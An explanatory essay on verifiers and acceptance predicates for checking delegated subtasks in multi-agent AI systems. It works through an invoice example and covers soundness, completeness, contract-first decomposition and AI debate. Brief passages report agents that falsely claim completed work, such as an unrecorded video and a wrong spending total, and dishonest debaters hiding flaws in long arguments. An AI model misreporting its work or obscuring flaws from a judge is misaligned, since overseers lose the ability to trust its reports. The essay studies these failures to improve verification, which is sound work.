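# Verifiers and acceptance predicates as the basis for dividing tasks among AI agents

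## What a subtask, a verifier and an acceptance predicate are

When one AI system splits a job into subtasks and gives them to other systems, something has to decide whether each subtask is done. A verifier is the procedure that decides this, and an acceptance predicate is the condition it tests. Software testers have used both ideas since the 1970s under the name "test oracle". They matter more now because language models split the job, do the work and often check it too, sometimes with no person reading what they send each other.

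### Agents, orchestrators and handoffs

Most people who build AI agents use the term to mean a large language model (LLM) that runs in a loop with tools. The model reads the situation, calls a tool such as a web search or a code interpreter, reads the result, and repeats this until it stops. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The term has no settled definition. Darous (2026), in *Agentic AI*, written for the French data protection authority, cites an OECD report of February 2026 that found around ten proposed definitions. The differences hardly matter for checking work. An agent takes many steps on its own and leaves a record of its messages and tool calls. The record of one attempt is called a trajectory.

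A multi-agent system runs several agents, each in a separate conversation. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends a pattern to newcomers in which a lead agent splits the task, hands out the parts and receives the results. The lead agent is called the orchestrator, or the planner when the discussion is only about how it splits the task. The agents that carry out the parts are called executors. Anthropic tried this pattern on a request for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The lead agent divided the search among subagents and the system found the correct answers, while a single agent searching one step at a time failed.

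Many jobs do not divide so cleanly, because one part needs the output of another. Planners often write such a job as a directed acyclic graph, in which each node is a subtask, each arrow carries one subtask's output to another, and no path leads back to its start. VeriMAP, a system described in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), runs each subtask in such a graph only after the subtasks it depends on. Each executor gets its own instruction and the outputs of earlier nodes, but never the original task. Work moves on only when a check passes. By default, VeriMAP allows three attempts at a subtask before it makes a new plan.

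A handoff is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. VeriMAP requires everything that crosses a handoff to have a fixed structure and a name that stays the same throughout the plan, so that a later agent can refer to an earlier result without guessing. Xu and colleagues trace many failures to handoffs. For instance, one agent returns raw text where the next needs structured data, or takes "summarize key claim" to mean "summarise every paragraph".

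### The invoice job

Suppose an orchestrator must use 200 scanned invoices to report a company's spending for last quarter in euros. It splits the job among three executor agents. Agent A reads each scan and extracts a record with the supplier, invoice number, date, amount and currency. Agent B converts the amounts to euros. Agent C adds them up and writes a one-page summary for the finance director.

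The graph is a chain from A to B to C. A passes a table of 200 rows to B, which adds a column for the exchange rate and one for the euro amount and passes the table to C. C returns a total and a page of text.

Agent B never opens a scan, so if A misreads 1,250.00 as 12,500.00, B will convert the wrong figure correctly and C will add it in. The orchestrator therefore needs to know whether A's table is correct before B starts.

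The acceptance predicate for A could be that the table holds exactly one record for each scan, and every field in the record matches that scan. An acceptance predicate is a condition that a result either meets or does not meet (formally, a function that returns true or false). It does not specify how to check the result, which is the verifier's job. The verifier might be a clerk who compares rows with scans, a second language model, or a ten-line script that counts rows. All three would be checking the same predicate, but with very different accuracy.

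The literature seldom distinguishes the condition from the procedure. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes a test oracle as a procedure in its introduction and as a predicate in its definitions. Xu and colleagues use the term "verification functions", and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "graders".

### What the verifier can see

A verifier judges a result from evidence, which may leave out what matters. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that writes verifiers automatically and distinguishes three kinds of evidence: the environment before the work began, the trajectory, and the environment afterwards. The evidence a verifier receives depends on the setting. On τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, it gets the messages and the database before and after. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench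 Verified, it gets only the altered code.

In the invoice job, the starting state is the folder of scans and the final state is the saved table. A verifier that sees only the table can count rows and detect a missing currency, but it cannot tell that 12,500.00 should be 1,250.00. If it also sees the scans, it might catch that error. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (2026) tests this dependence by keeping the run, the correct verdict and the verifier fixed, varying how much of the run the verifier can see, and recording whether correct verdicts remain correct.

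The executor's own account of its work is the weakest evidence. Zhang and colleagues point out that an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without cancelling it, and only the database shows whether it did. They therefore compare the state before and after the run wherever that can settle the question, and use the trajectory only for what the state cannot show. In *VeriCUA* (2026), on agents that operate computers and phones, an agent claimed success after recording three clips when the user had asked for one video. Two other verifiers passed the run, but a check of the device's media store refuted the claim. Designers of robot software follow the same rule. *RegenHarness* (2026) accepts a machine's own "done" signal as evidence but never as the sole authority, and *PhyAgentOS* (2026) gives the verifier a bundle of evidence when a run ends, without automatically labelling the run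 a success.

The final state can also lack information a verifier needs. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant whose user asked it to track February's spending and update a savings report. The agent replied that it had done so. The saved report gave $1,147 for Amazon purchases, but the account data the agent had retrieved came to $1,832.48. Someone reading the report would notice the error only by comparing it with the trajectory. One of the 30 criteria in the task's rubric was whether the agent had consulted a particular bank account before reporting the total, and a verifier can check that only in the trajectory. Agent B's table has the same problem, because it shows an exchange rate but a verifier needs B's log to check whether B looked the rate up.

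### The instruction, the predicate and the aim

The instruction is the text that the executor receives, such as "convert every amount to euros". The predicate for B could be much more exact and require that each euro amount equal the original amount converted at the European Central Bank's reference rate for the invoice date, to the nearest cent. The orchestrator's aim is to find out what the company spent, which is different from both the instruction and the predicate.

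An executor can follow its instruction faithfully and still fail the predicate. B might use today's exchange rates because nobody mentioned dates. Anthropic reports the same fault in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, where the instructions for a task could call for a script without naming a file path even though the tests required a particular one. The evaluation group METR found tasks where agents were told to reach a stated score but had to exceed it to pass. Models that followed the instructions scored lower than models that ignored the stated goal.

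A result can also meet the predicate but miss the aim. If someone scanned one invoice twice, A will produce a faithful record of each scan and the predicate will hold, but the company will appear to have spent more than it did. Unwritten requirements have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a refund where company policy requires the agent to get confirmation first and report back afterwards, though the task text mentions neither. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) connects such gaps to a general problem in AI alignment, where a system optimises a stated objective that has diverged from the true goal. A good result can also fail the test. On a τ²-bench flight-booking task, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the test as written, though Anthropic judged that its solution was better for the user.

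Part of the remedy is to write predicates that test outcomes rather than methods. The checks in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) query the running software for the right answer instead of looking for particular commands, so any correct method passes. RegenHarness adds a separate final verifier that checks the result against the original goal once all the steps have passed their own checks.

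### Kinds of verifier

Five kinds come up again and again:

- A proof checker, such as the one in the Lean language, accepts a formal proof only if every step follows, and could certify that B's conversion program rounds correctly for every possible amount.
- A test program runs fixed checks on a result, for example that A's table has 200 rows and that every currency code exists.
- A state comparison sets the environment after the work against the environment before it, and would show whether the agents added the new records to the accounts database and left the old ones alone.
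- A model judge is a language model that reads the result against criteria in ordinary words, such as whether C's summary describes the largest expenses fairly.
- A human reviewer is a person who does the same, perhaps a clerk who opens twenty of the scans at random.

Even the strictest of these methods leaves something unchecked. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that Lean checks the proof but not the language model's choice of statement to prove. Anthropic describes the trade-offs between code, models and people as checkers. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Models can judge open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need calibration against people. People set the standard but are slow and expensive. Anthropic advises using deterministic checks where possible and models where necessary, and a single subtask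 can have both. Tomašev and colleagues also consider who should do the checking, and add outside auditors, cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, and votes among several agents.

### How a verdict can be wrong

Calling a verdict wrong assumes that there is a right one. Barr and colleagues assume a "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer, but concede that nobody has one except in the most trivial cases. By that standard, a result is correct if it actually meets its acceptance predicate.

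A false accept is a wrong result that the verifier passes. The script that counts A's rows and checks for a number in every amount field will pass the table with the wrong amount, 12,500.00, in it. A false reject is a correct result that the verifier fails, as when A copies an amount from a German invoice as "1.250,00" and the script requires a decimal point. Mistakes this small can have large effects. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark about reproducing published research, partly because the grader penalised "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". The score rose to 95% after Anthropic fixed this and other faults and made the software around the model less restrictive.

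*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the two errors the miss and the false alarm. The term "false positive" is best avoided because it can mean either error. Sanayei and colleagues count a failed criterion as positive, so their false positives are false rejects, whereas a false positive is a false accept for anyone who counts acceptance as positive.

Those are errors in single verdicts, while soundness and completeness are properties of the verifier across every result it could be given. A verifier is sound if everything it accepts is correct. Suppose the predicate for C's total is that it equals the sum of B's euro column. A script that adds the column again in whole cents and passes only an exact match is sound, because it rejects every wrong total. Test suites are usually not sound. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) gives the example of a program that should recognise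 prime numbers but is tested only on whether it returns true for 3. A program that returns true for 3 and for nothing else passes.

A verifier is complete if it accepts every correct result. One that compares B's table character by character with a reference copy is incomplete, because it rejects a correct table whose rows are in a different order. Matching the rows by supplier and invoice number would fix this.

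Either property is easy to get alone, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. For simple arithmetic like C's total, a script can have both. Barr and colleagues note that no verifier can have both in general, and a theorem proves this for computer programs. Verification tools such as Verus are sound with respect to the specification they receive but must reject some correct programs.

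When a verifier cannot be certain, soundness and completeness become error rates. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026) defines a soundness error as accepting a false claim, even from a prover who picks its strategy to deceive, and a completeness error as rejecting an honest proof of a true one. Model judges have no guaranteed bound on either error. According to *Trust but Verify* (2026), they may reject sound arguments and overlook flawed ones when the subject is near the limit of their competence. In the analysis of *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), adding checks lowers the bound on accepting a false claim but also the bound on accepting a true one.

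A verifier abstains when it returns no verdict. One of the 200 scans may be too blurred for it to read the amount, or the script may crash halfway down the table. The verifiers that Zhang and colleagues generate return a pass, a fail or no verdict, and Anthropic suggests letting a model judge answer "Unknown" so that it does not make something up. Abstention calls for a different response from rejection. If the verifier rejects the table because a scan is blurred, A has to redo work that may be correct, when the job needs a better scan. The system of Sanayei and colleagues treats abstention as rejection, marking a criterion as unmet if it is still undecided when the budget runs out. That is the cautious choice for a gate, but an orchestrator that receives only the verdict cannot tell bad work from missing evidence.

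## Why a delegated subtask needs a verifier

The claim that a delegated subtask needs a verifier can mean one of two things. The strong version is that a subtask without a verifier has no definite content, so there is no fact about whether an executor has finished it. The weak version is that the subtask may be definite, but nobody, including the orchestrator that delegated it, can establish that it is finished.

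### The two claims, premise by premise

The argument for the strong claim has three premises:

1. A subtask has definite content only if something settles which results count as done.
2. The wording of the instruction does not settle this, because executors can read the same words differently.
3. Only a procedure that returns a verdict on each result can settle it.

Executors do misread instructions, but an acceptance predicate can define exactly what the orchestrator wants even when no general verifier for it exists. Suppose the orchestrator asks for a currency converter that never runs forever, whatever the input. Every program either meets that condition or doesn't, but a theorem of computer science shows that no procedure can decide which is true for all programs.

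The strong claim also implies that verifiers are infallible. If the verdict determined what the subtask required, a script that passed agent A's table with a wrong amount in it would make the table correct, and false accepts would be impossible.

The argument for the weak claim is about knowledge:

1. An orchestrator should build on a result only if it has good reason to think the result meets its acceptance predicate.
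2. The executor's own report that it has finished is not a good enough reason.
3. The only other good reason is a check of the result.

The first two premises are hard to dispute. The last step is doubtful, because an executor's track record or its promise to pay for any damage might also be a good reason to accept its work.

### Contract-first decomposition

Tomašev and colleagues propose a design rule called "contract-first decomposition", under which an orchestrator may delegate a subtask only if it can verify the outcome precisely. If the output would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the orchestrator keeps splitting the subtask until each piece can be verified with an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. The contract with the executor pairs each requirement with a way of verifying it and sets penalties for breach. Passing verification closes the subtask,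 releases the payment and updates the executor's reputation.

Under this rule, the orchestrator in the invoice job could not just ask agent C for a one-page summary. It would first have to separate out the total and a list of the five largest suppliers, which a script can check, and then decide how to handle the prose.

The framework has two exceptions. The first is a "complexity floor", below which an orchestrator can skip the whole procedure for short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, because negotiating, writing a contract and verifying all add overhead. The second is for work that is hard to verify, such as open-ended research, for which Tomašev and colleagues call for highly trusted executors or expensive human oversight. This second exception is hard to reconcile with the rule, because research that splits into checkable pieces needs no special trust, and the rule forbids delegating research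 that doesn't.

So far, the rule rests mostly on argument. Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but do not test it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateEval*, extend the idea to platforms where people offer their own agents to outside clients, but they have not yet built the dataset or run the evaluation. Xu and colleagues report gains from planned checks in VeriMAP, though on tasks that suit such checks. Whether the rule works more widely depends on two assumptions: that checking a piece takes less effort than doing it, and that a task nobody can check can be split into pieces that somebody can check.

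### Is checking cheaper than doing?

The first assumption has an exact counterpart in the theory of computation. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Formally, a problem L is in NP if there is a program M, running in time polynomial in the length of the input x, such that

x is a "yes" case of L ⟺ there is a proof y, of length polynomial in the length of x, with M(x, y) = 1.

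In Sudoku, x is the puzzle, y is the completed grid, and M checks the rows, columns and boxes. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this definition in which M can also query a human judge, so it covers arguments as well as puzzles.

Anyone with a verifier can, in principle, do the task by proposing candidates and testing each one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that the extra work in doing the task, compared with checking it, is therefore the search. The P versus NP question is whether some cleverer method can always avoid this search, and most computer scientists expect that none can.

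However, the definition guarantees an easy check only if the executor hands over y, the proof, since a bare answer may be no easier to check than to find. It also guarantees short proofs only for "yes" answers. A completed grid shows that a Sudoku has a solution, but there may be no comparably short proof that a very large Sudoku has none.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier’s Law*, a post from July 2025, carries the idea over to machine learning. The "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

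- people agree on what a good solution is;
- a check takes seconds;
- many checks can run at once;
- the verdict follows the quality of the solution closely;
- solutions can be ranked, instead of only passing or failing.

The reason is that a neural network learns most from many attempts that each return a clear signal. As evidence for the law, Wei observes that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But Wei also acknowledges that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular, so the popular benchmarks include few of the tasks needed to test the law properly.

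The law is about training, and Wei does not claim that checking always takes less work than doing the task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment to propose but would take years to test. Agent A's work is similar to the 900-digit sum, since the only way to check an amount against a scan is to read the scan again.

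A verifier can quickly judge any number of solutions if it has an answer key or a good set of test cases prepared in advance. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests included, from problems that are checkable only with privileged information, such as a competition question with a known answer. An orchestrator seldom has such an answer, because it would not need agents to find last quarter's spending, for example, if it already knew the figure.

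John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, makes the more basic objection that NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it can't show that checking is easier than doing in general. Outside NP, checking can be harder. It is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it halts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth traces much of his disagreement about AI with Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, to Christiano's view that verifying solutions is generally easy.

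A client who wants a program that halts can reject any unclear program and ask for one that plainly halts, for instance because it contains no loops. This is a good reply to the halting example, because the client doesn't have to judge every possible program. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026), which is about formal grammars, helps to explain why this works. Whoever generates a sentence chooses it, while whoever has to recognise one must handle whatever they are given, so the difficulty depends on the input. Being able to refuse unclear work gives the client some choice over what to check.

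A client that refuses programs too complicated to check will also send back some correct ones. Refusal also protects less well against an executor that is trying to get bad work through, since such an executor will look for flawed programs that seem plainly fine. This matters less if someone else can point out the flaw, because a claim that a particular bug exists is usually easy to confirm by running the program and watching it fail.

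Experiments with language models support a modest version of the premise. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own step-by-step solutions to open-ended mathematics problems and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. On all but a few problems, each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. Even a mediocre checker would show part of this gap, because a lucky guess is far more likely to produce a correct yes-or-no verdict than a correct proof step. *The Future of Facts* (2026) similarly notes that a model verifying a factual claim often only has to choose between "true" and "false", whereas a model answering a factual question must produce a whole sequence of words.

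These comparisons leave out the work of writing the check. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) finds that language models' advantage at checking does not carry over to writing down the set of acceptable answers themselves. Checking takes little work once a specification exists, but a model that writes the specification can omit correct answers undetected, and every later check will then wrongly reject them. The result applies to models that write the specification in one attempt without outside feedback. Training, external signals or using several models together can improve their performance. Contract-first decomposition has the orchestrator write the specification, so a fair comparison would weigh the work of doing a subtask against the work of writing and applying its check.

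### Splitting until every piece is checkable

Suppose the orchestrator wants the finance director to approve a new purchasing system, and asks an agent for a persuasive introduction to the proposal. It can split this request into conditions it can check: the first paragraph names the system, every figure matches the table, and the text stays under 300 words. But an introduction can meet all of these conditions and persuade nobody, because persuasiveness is a property of the whole text and depends on the reader. The orchestrator could show the text to a hundred managers and count how many change their minds, but that is slow, and the finance director may not react as they do. Otherwise it must use what *Rubric Curriculum RL* calls an approximate quality judgment. Choosing drafts with such a judgment raises the expected quality but doesn't guarantee a good draft.

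Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, offers a reason why writing is hard to split into subtasks. In code, whether a token (a word or fragment of a word) is correct depends largely on nearby tokens, so a verifier can catch many errors by checking one small section at a time. In a poem, whether a token is correct can depend on the rhyme scheme and tone of the whole text, including lines not yet written. Majumdar measured how much the tokens at different positions reveal about one another in five public benchmarks. In the coding and mathematics tasks, the dependence was concentrated near each token, while in news summaries and stories it was weaker but spread throughout. This evidence is suggestive at best, because Majumdar measured only 32 positions and used a simpler quantity than the theory requires.

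A report that a program has no bugs is harder to check than a report of a specific bug. If a reviewing agent says that B's conversion program fails on Japanese yen, the orchestrator can run the program on yen and see. A claim that the program has no bugs covers every possible input. Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, any non-trivial question about what they compute. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of the theorem for the tools that analyse and verify programs. They also show that when the set of possible assertions about programs is finite, finding true assertions and checking them are equivalent problems in terms of computability, so checking has no advantage in that respect.

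The orchestrator can avoid this problem by asking for something checkable instead. It might ask for a formal proof of B's short program, or for a review of each function and 500 passed tests if the program is larger. Only the proof establishes that a kind of bug is absent. A program can pass all 500 tests and still have that bug, and functions that were reviewed separately can still fail when they run together.

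In open-ended research, the orchestrator may not know what subtasks are needed. If the task is to explain why spending rose last quarter, the orchestrator can check that each cited invoice exists, that the quotations match and that the calculations reproduce. But a report can pass all these checks and still miss the main cause, such as a supplier nobody thought to examine. The right subtasks often depend on what earlier ones find, so the orchestrator cannot write all the contracts in advance.

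In these cases, splitting helps with only part of the job, and the part left out is often what the orchestrator most wanted. Research on AI debate has also found that a flaw can stay hidden even when the pieces cover the whole task and a judge can check each one.

### When splitting hides the flaw

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge who could not settle the question alone. The debaters break the question into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that the judge can assess. They follow only one path through the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version a person could check throughout may be too long for even the AI to write out. Checking every claim would also take a lot of work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) states that if each claim splits into q parts and the splitting continues for d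 levels, there are q^d claims at the bottom. With five parts and six levels, that makes 15,625 claims.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, largely on physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem. Such an argument has a few flawed steps but is too long to search, and neither debater knows where the flaws are. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can only say that any particular step is probably fine.

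Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is known not to be prime although nobody can find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors, then splits this into two claims, that it has none below some number X and none above it. The honest debater can use a primality test to prove that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Splitting either claim again repeats the difficulty. Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a debate, since a judge could learn to distrust arguments with that structure. They found the physics arguments harder to tell from honest ones.

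A dishonest debater can build a long, fragile argument with a simple method. The debater picks a subclaim that is likely to be true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats. Honest arguments can look just as long and fragile. Barnes and Christiano drew out two honest arguments in which less than half of the argument tree already had around 30 steps, and judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side.

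They conclude that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or fails only when many steps are wrong. If one of the 200 amounts in the invoice table is wrong, a clerk who opens 20 scans at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If 20 amounts are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 89%. A random check is therefore much better at detecting widespread error than a single wrong amount.

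An orchestrator that checks every piece, as contract-first decomposition requires, avoids the problem as long as its checks are sound and the pieces together make up the whole task. The problem returns when there are too many pieces to check. It can also arise without dishonesty, since mathematicians have believed some incorrect proofs for years. It is unclear how often it would arise in delegated work. Barnes and Christiano describe what happened in their debates but give no rate.

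Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. The prover, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim. These steps repeat until a human judges the last subclaim. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she got its direction right.

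This removes Bob's need to find the flaw. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only 0.1, and if she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, his error falls to 0.01. She can profit from a false argument only if she can find a mistake in Bob's probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can keep her expected gain small with computing effort comparable to hers. The result assumes that each split has few parts, because Bob's effort grows exponentially with the number of parts.

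For true claims, the guarantee requires the argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two thirds did. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so ρ is 4. If an argument needs all q of its steps, as with the exact total of 200 invoices, then ρ = q, because errors can fall on different steps and their probabilities add up. The protocol saves work over a full check mainly when ρ is much smaller than q, so it suits questions with plenty of independent evidence better than long chains in which every step must be right.

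The protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues rejects a true claim when Alice can find no stable way to split it, so it keeps soundness but gives up some completeness. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint by redefining stability. The guarantee is still proved only for idealised debaters. Bob can stop Alice from winning with a bad argument, but the protocol doesn't locate the flaw, so an orchestrator still can't identify which piece to send back for repair.

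### Tasks with no single standard

Some tasks resist checking however well anyone splits them, because competent judges disagree about the result. Majumdar's classification separates this from a mere lack of information. Let X be the input, Y the correct output and H(Y) the uncertainty about the output before anyone sees the input. The mutual information I(X;Y) is the part of that uncertainty that the input removes. Majumdar defines a task's reliability ceiling as

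R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y),

and splits the shortfall, 1 − R*, into two parts. The resolvable gap, δ_r, comes from context that exists but is missing from the input. The subjective gap, δ_u, comes from matters of taste or culture that have no fixed value. Outputs that do the same job count as one, so a task can have many correct programs and still have a ceiling of 1.

| Class | Gaps | Majumdar's examples | In the invoice job |
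|---|---|---|---|
| Fully verifiable | δ_r = 0, δ_u = 0 | Formal proofs, arithmetic, fully specified code | Adding B's euro column |
| Ideally verifiable | δ_r > 0, δ_u = 0 | Factual questions, ambiguous specifications, medical diagnosis | Converting to euros when nobody has said which day's rate to use |
| Unverifiable | δ_u > 0 | Creative writing, open-ended advice | Writing a summary that is "fair" |

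An orchestrator can use the classes to decide what to do next. If a subtask is ideally verifiable, the orchestrator should look for the missing context before splitting anything. For example, one sentence about exchange rates would move B's work into the first class. The name "fully verifiable" can mislead, because it means only that the input determines the right output. Majumdar notes that computing this output may still be intractable.

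Majumdar also proves that if δ_u is above zero, no deterministic verifier can be perfectly accurate. Such a verifier is a function V(x, y) that takes the input and the output and returns 1 or 0. For a given input, it accepts a fixed set of outputs, but which outputs are actually acceptable varies from one evaluator to another. Suppose the finance director wants a summary in three sentences and the head of purchasing wants every supplier named. If one accepts a page that the other rejects, V's single answer will be wrong by one of their standards. If 60% of evaluators would accept the page, V can agree with at most 60% of evaluators about it.

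The difficulty with "write a fair summary" is that nothing in the input determines which summaries are acceptable. Having several acceptable summaries is not a problem, since a verifier can accept them all. An orchestrator can remove the difficulty by changing the predicate, for instance to "the finance director approves the summary" or "at least seven of ten managers approve it". Either condition has a definite answer, though another reader might have wanted a different one. The strong claim has some truth here, because the task is not fully specified until someone chooses the verifier.

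### Delegating on trust

People often delegate work without checking it. Few patients could check a surgeon's work, and most clients don't audit their accountants. They rely on trust, reputation, or the ability to sue. If this is reasonable among people, requiring an orchestrator to verify every subtask seems excessive.

Reputation is a record of earlier verdicts on an agent's work. Tomašev and colleagues define it as a verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as the threshold that each delegator sets for itself. If an executor has extracted 1,000 invoices under inspection and got 990 right, the orchestrator has good reason to accept the next one without checking it. That reason depends on the earlier checks, and it holds only if the next invoice is like the ones already checked. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that an executor can build a good record by accepting only easy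 work.

This is a problem for the advice to use trusted executors when work is hard to verify. If nobody can tell good research from bad, few errors are recorded, so a high reputation means little. Trust works best for work that can be checked but isn't worth checking every time. For work that can only be checked later, such as a forecast, judgments of trust can at least improve as results come in.

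Making an executor liable for bad work postpones the check and often leaves it to someone else. Economists distinguish verifiable from unverifiable information. *What Info Is Verifiable?* gives the example that people can insure against rain but not against feeling discouraged, because a court can establish whether it rained. An executor's promise to pay for bad work is likewise worth most when a third party can tell that the work was bad. Tomašev and colleagues propose that executors post a bond and that the system presume success unless the delegator objects within a set period. This makes checks rarer, but someone still has to notice a fault and an adjudicator has to confirm it.

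Long chains of delegation weaken liability further. If A delegates to B and B to C, A has no contract with C and must rely on B to have checked C's work. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full responsibility for everything further down or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Compensation also doesn't help the orchestrator at the handoff, because the right to claim damages does not correct a wrong figure that has already gone into the quarterly report.

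The strong claim therefore fails, except for subtasks whose standard depends on who is judging. A subtask needs an acceptance predicate to have definite content, whether or not anyone can test the predicate. The weak claim holds if its last premise is relaxed. An orchestrator can have good reason to accept an unchecked result, but that reason depends on past checks of similar work. Liability can make the executor more careful and cover some of the loss, but by itself it does not show that the subtask is complete.

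## Binary acceptance predicates

A binary acceptance predicate classifies every possible result of a subtask as done or not done. This suits a handoff, where the orchestrator either passes a result on or holds it back.

### The formal definition

Zhang and colleagues use a notation that covers most agent tasks. T is the task statement, E₀ is the state of the environment before the work begins, τ is the executor's trajectory, and E_f is the state afterwards. A verifier V takes whichever of these it can see and returns one of three verdicts:

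V(T, E₀, τ, E_f) ∈ {PASS, FAIL, no verdict}

Judging those verdicts requires a correctness relation R(T, E₀, τ, E_f), which is true when the run did what the orchestrator needed from the subtask. A well-written acceptance predicate is true in exactly the same cases as R. Errors can enter at two points, since the orchestrator can write a predicate that differs from R, and the verifier can misapply the predicate. In this notation, soundness and completeness are implications that must hold for every run:

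- soundness: V = PASS ⟹ R
- completeness: R ⟹ V = PASS

A FAIL from a verifier that is sound but not complete does not show that the result is wrong, and a PASS from one that is complete but not sound does not show that it is right. Abstaining never violates soundness, but abstaining on a correct result violates completeness.

Most predicates join several checks with "and". *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives the example of an agent that writes an invoice to a database:

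C(E_f) = [the row exists] ∧ [its invoice number is right] ∧ [its amount is right]

A verifier that tests only whether the row exists will pass a write that stopped halfway and left the wrong amount.

The definition includes the starting state because success often means changing something. As *PhyAgentOS* points out, a picture of an open container does not show that the robot opened it. *AgentProofBench* (2026), a benchmark of verifiers for web tasks, therefore gives each verifier access to the states before and after the work. The verifier answers Pass, Fail or Unknown, and a separate reference check, hidden from the verifier, determines whether the task was complete. Crashes and timeouts count as errors, not Unknown, so that a broken program is not mistaken for insufficient evidence.

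### What the checker may see and what it tests

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, divides acceptance into two parts. An exposure predicate, Exp, determines which records may reach the final checker. It covers the extra help an executor may use and the changes it has permission to make. The final checker then tests the output itself. If x is the task, z the output, t the record of the work and σ the extra help, Lu's soundness condition is

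Exp(x, σ, t) ∧ A(x, z, t) ⟹ R(x, z)

where A(x, z, t) means that the final checker accepts. In words, if the record is permissible and the checker accepts the output, the output is correct.

Lu illustrates a violation of this condition with a small program repair task. A function should return an item from a three-item list, or a default value if the position is outside the list. The original program mishandles positions that are too high or too low, and an incomplete repair fixes only those that are too high. A checker that tests positions 0, 2, 3 and 4 accepts this repair, although the repaired program still returns the last item instead of the default at position −1. The checker gives the same answer every time, but it is not sound for the task. Testing all eight positions from −3 to 4 would make it sound, because the task covers only those positions.

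The contract also separates two kinds of improvement that can look the same in a success rate. An executor may get better at finding outputs that the checker would always have accepted, or a rule change may make some tasks solvable that previously had no acceptable output. Only the second kind changes the set of tasks with at least one acceptable output, which Lu calls the "closure frontier".

Lu demonstrates the difference with small logic programs. Each program is a tree of seven gates with eight inputs, and each gate can be AND, OR or XOR, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 programs. The task is to find the program that reproduces a hidden table of outputs. One search policy proposes programs in a fixed order until the verifier accepts one. The other uses the same order, but the verifier returns an input that each rejected program got wrong, and the policy skips every later program that would also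 get it wrong.

Lu ran both policies on all 2,187 targets in sixteen different orders. The policy without feedback needed 1,094 verifier calls on average, which is the midpoint of the list. The policy with feedback needed 10.42 on average and never more than 35. Both eventually solved every target.

Feedback reduces only the number of verifier calls. The policy with feedback still goes through the same programs to decide which to skip, so it helps most when a verifier call takes much more time or compute than this filtering. The experiment also used no language model, and its verifier was always right. If a verifier wrongly reported an error in a correct program, the policy would discard that program and might never return to it.

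Changing the permissions changed coverage. When the agent could edit only the four gates nearest the inputs, it could solve just 81 targets. Lu proves that no search under those permissions can find a program that outputs 1 whenever the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. The top gate has to stay AND, so the program outputs 1 only if both halves of the tree do. But when the first four inputs are all 1 and the last four are all 0, the second half outputs 0, because AND, OR and XOR all output 0 when their inputs are all 0.

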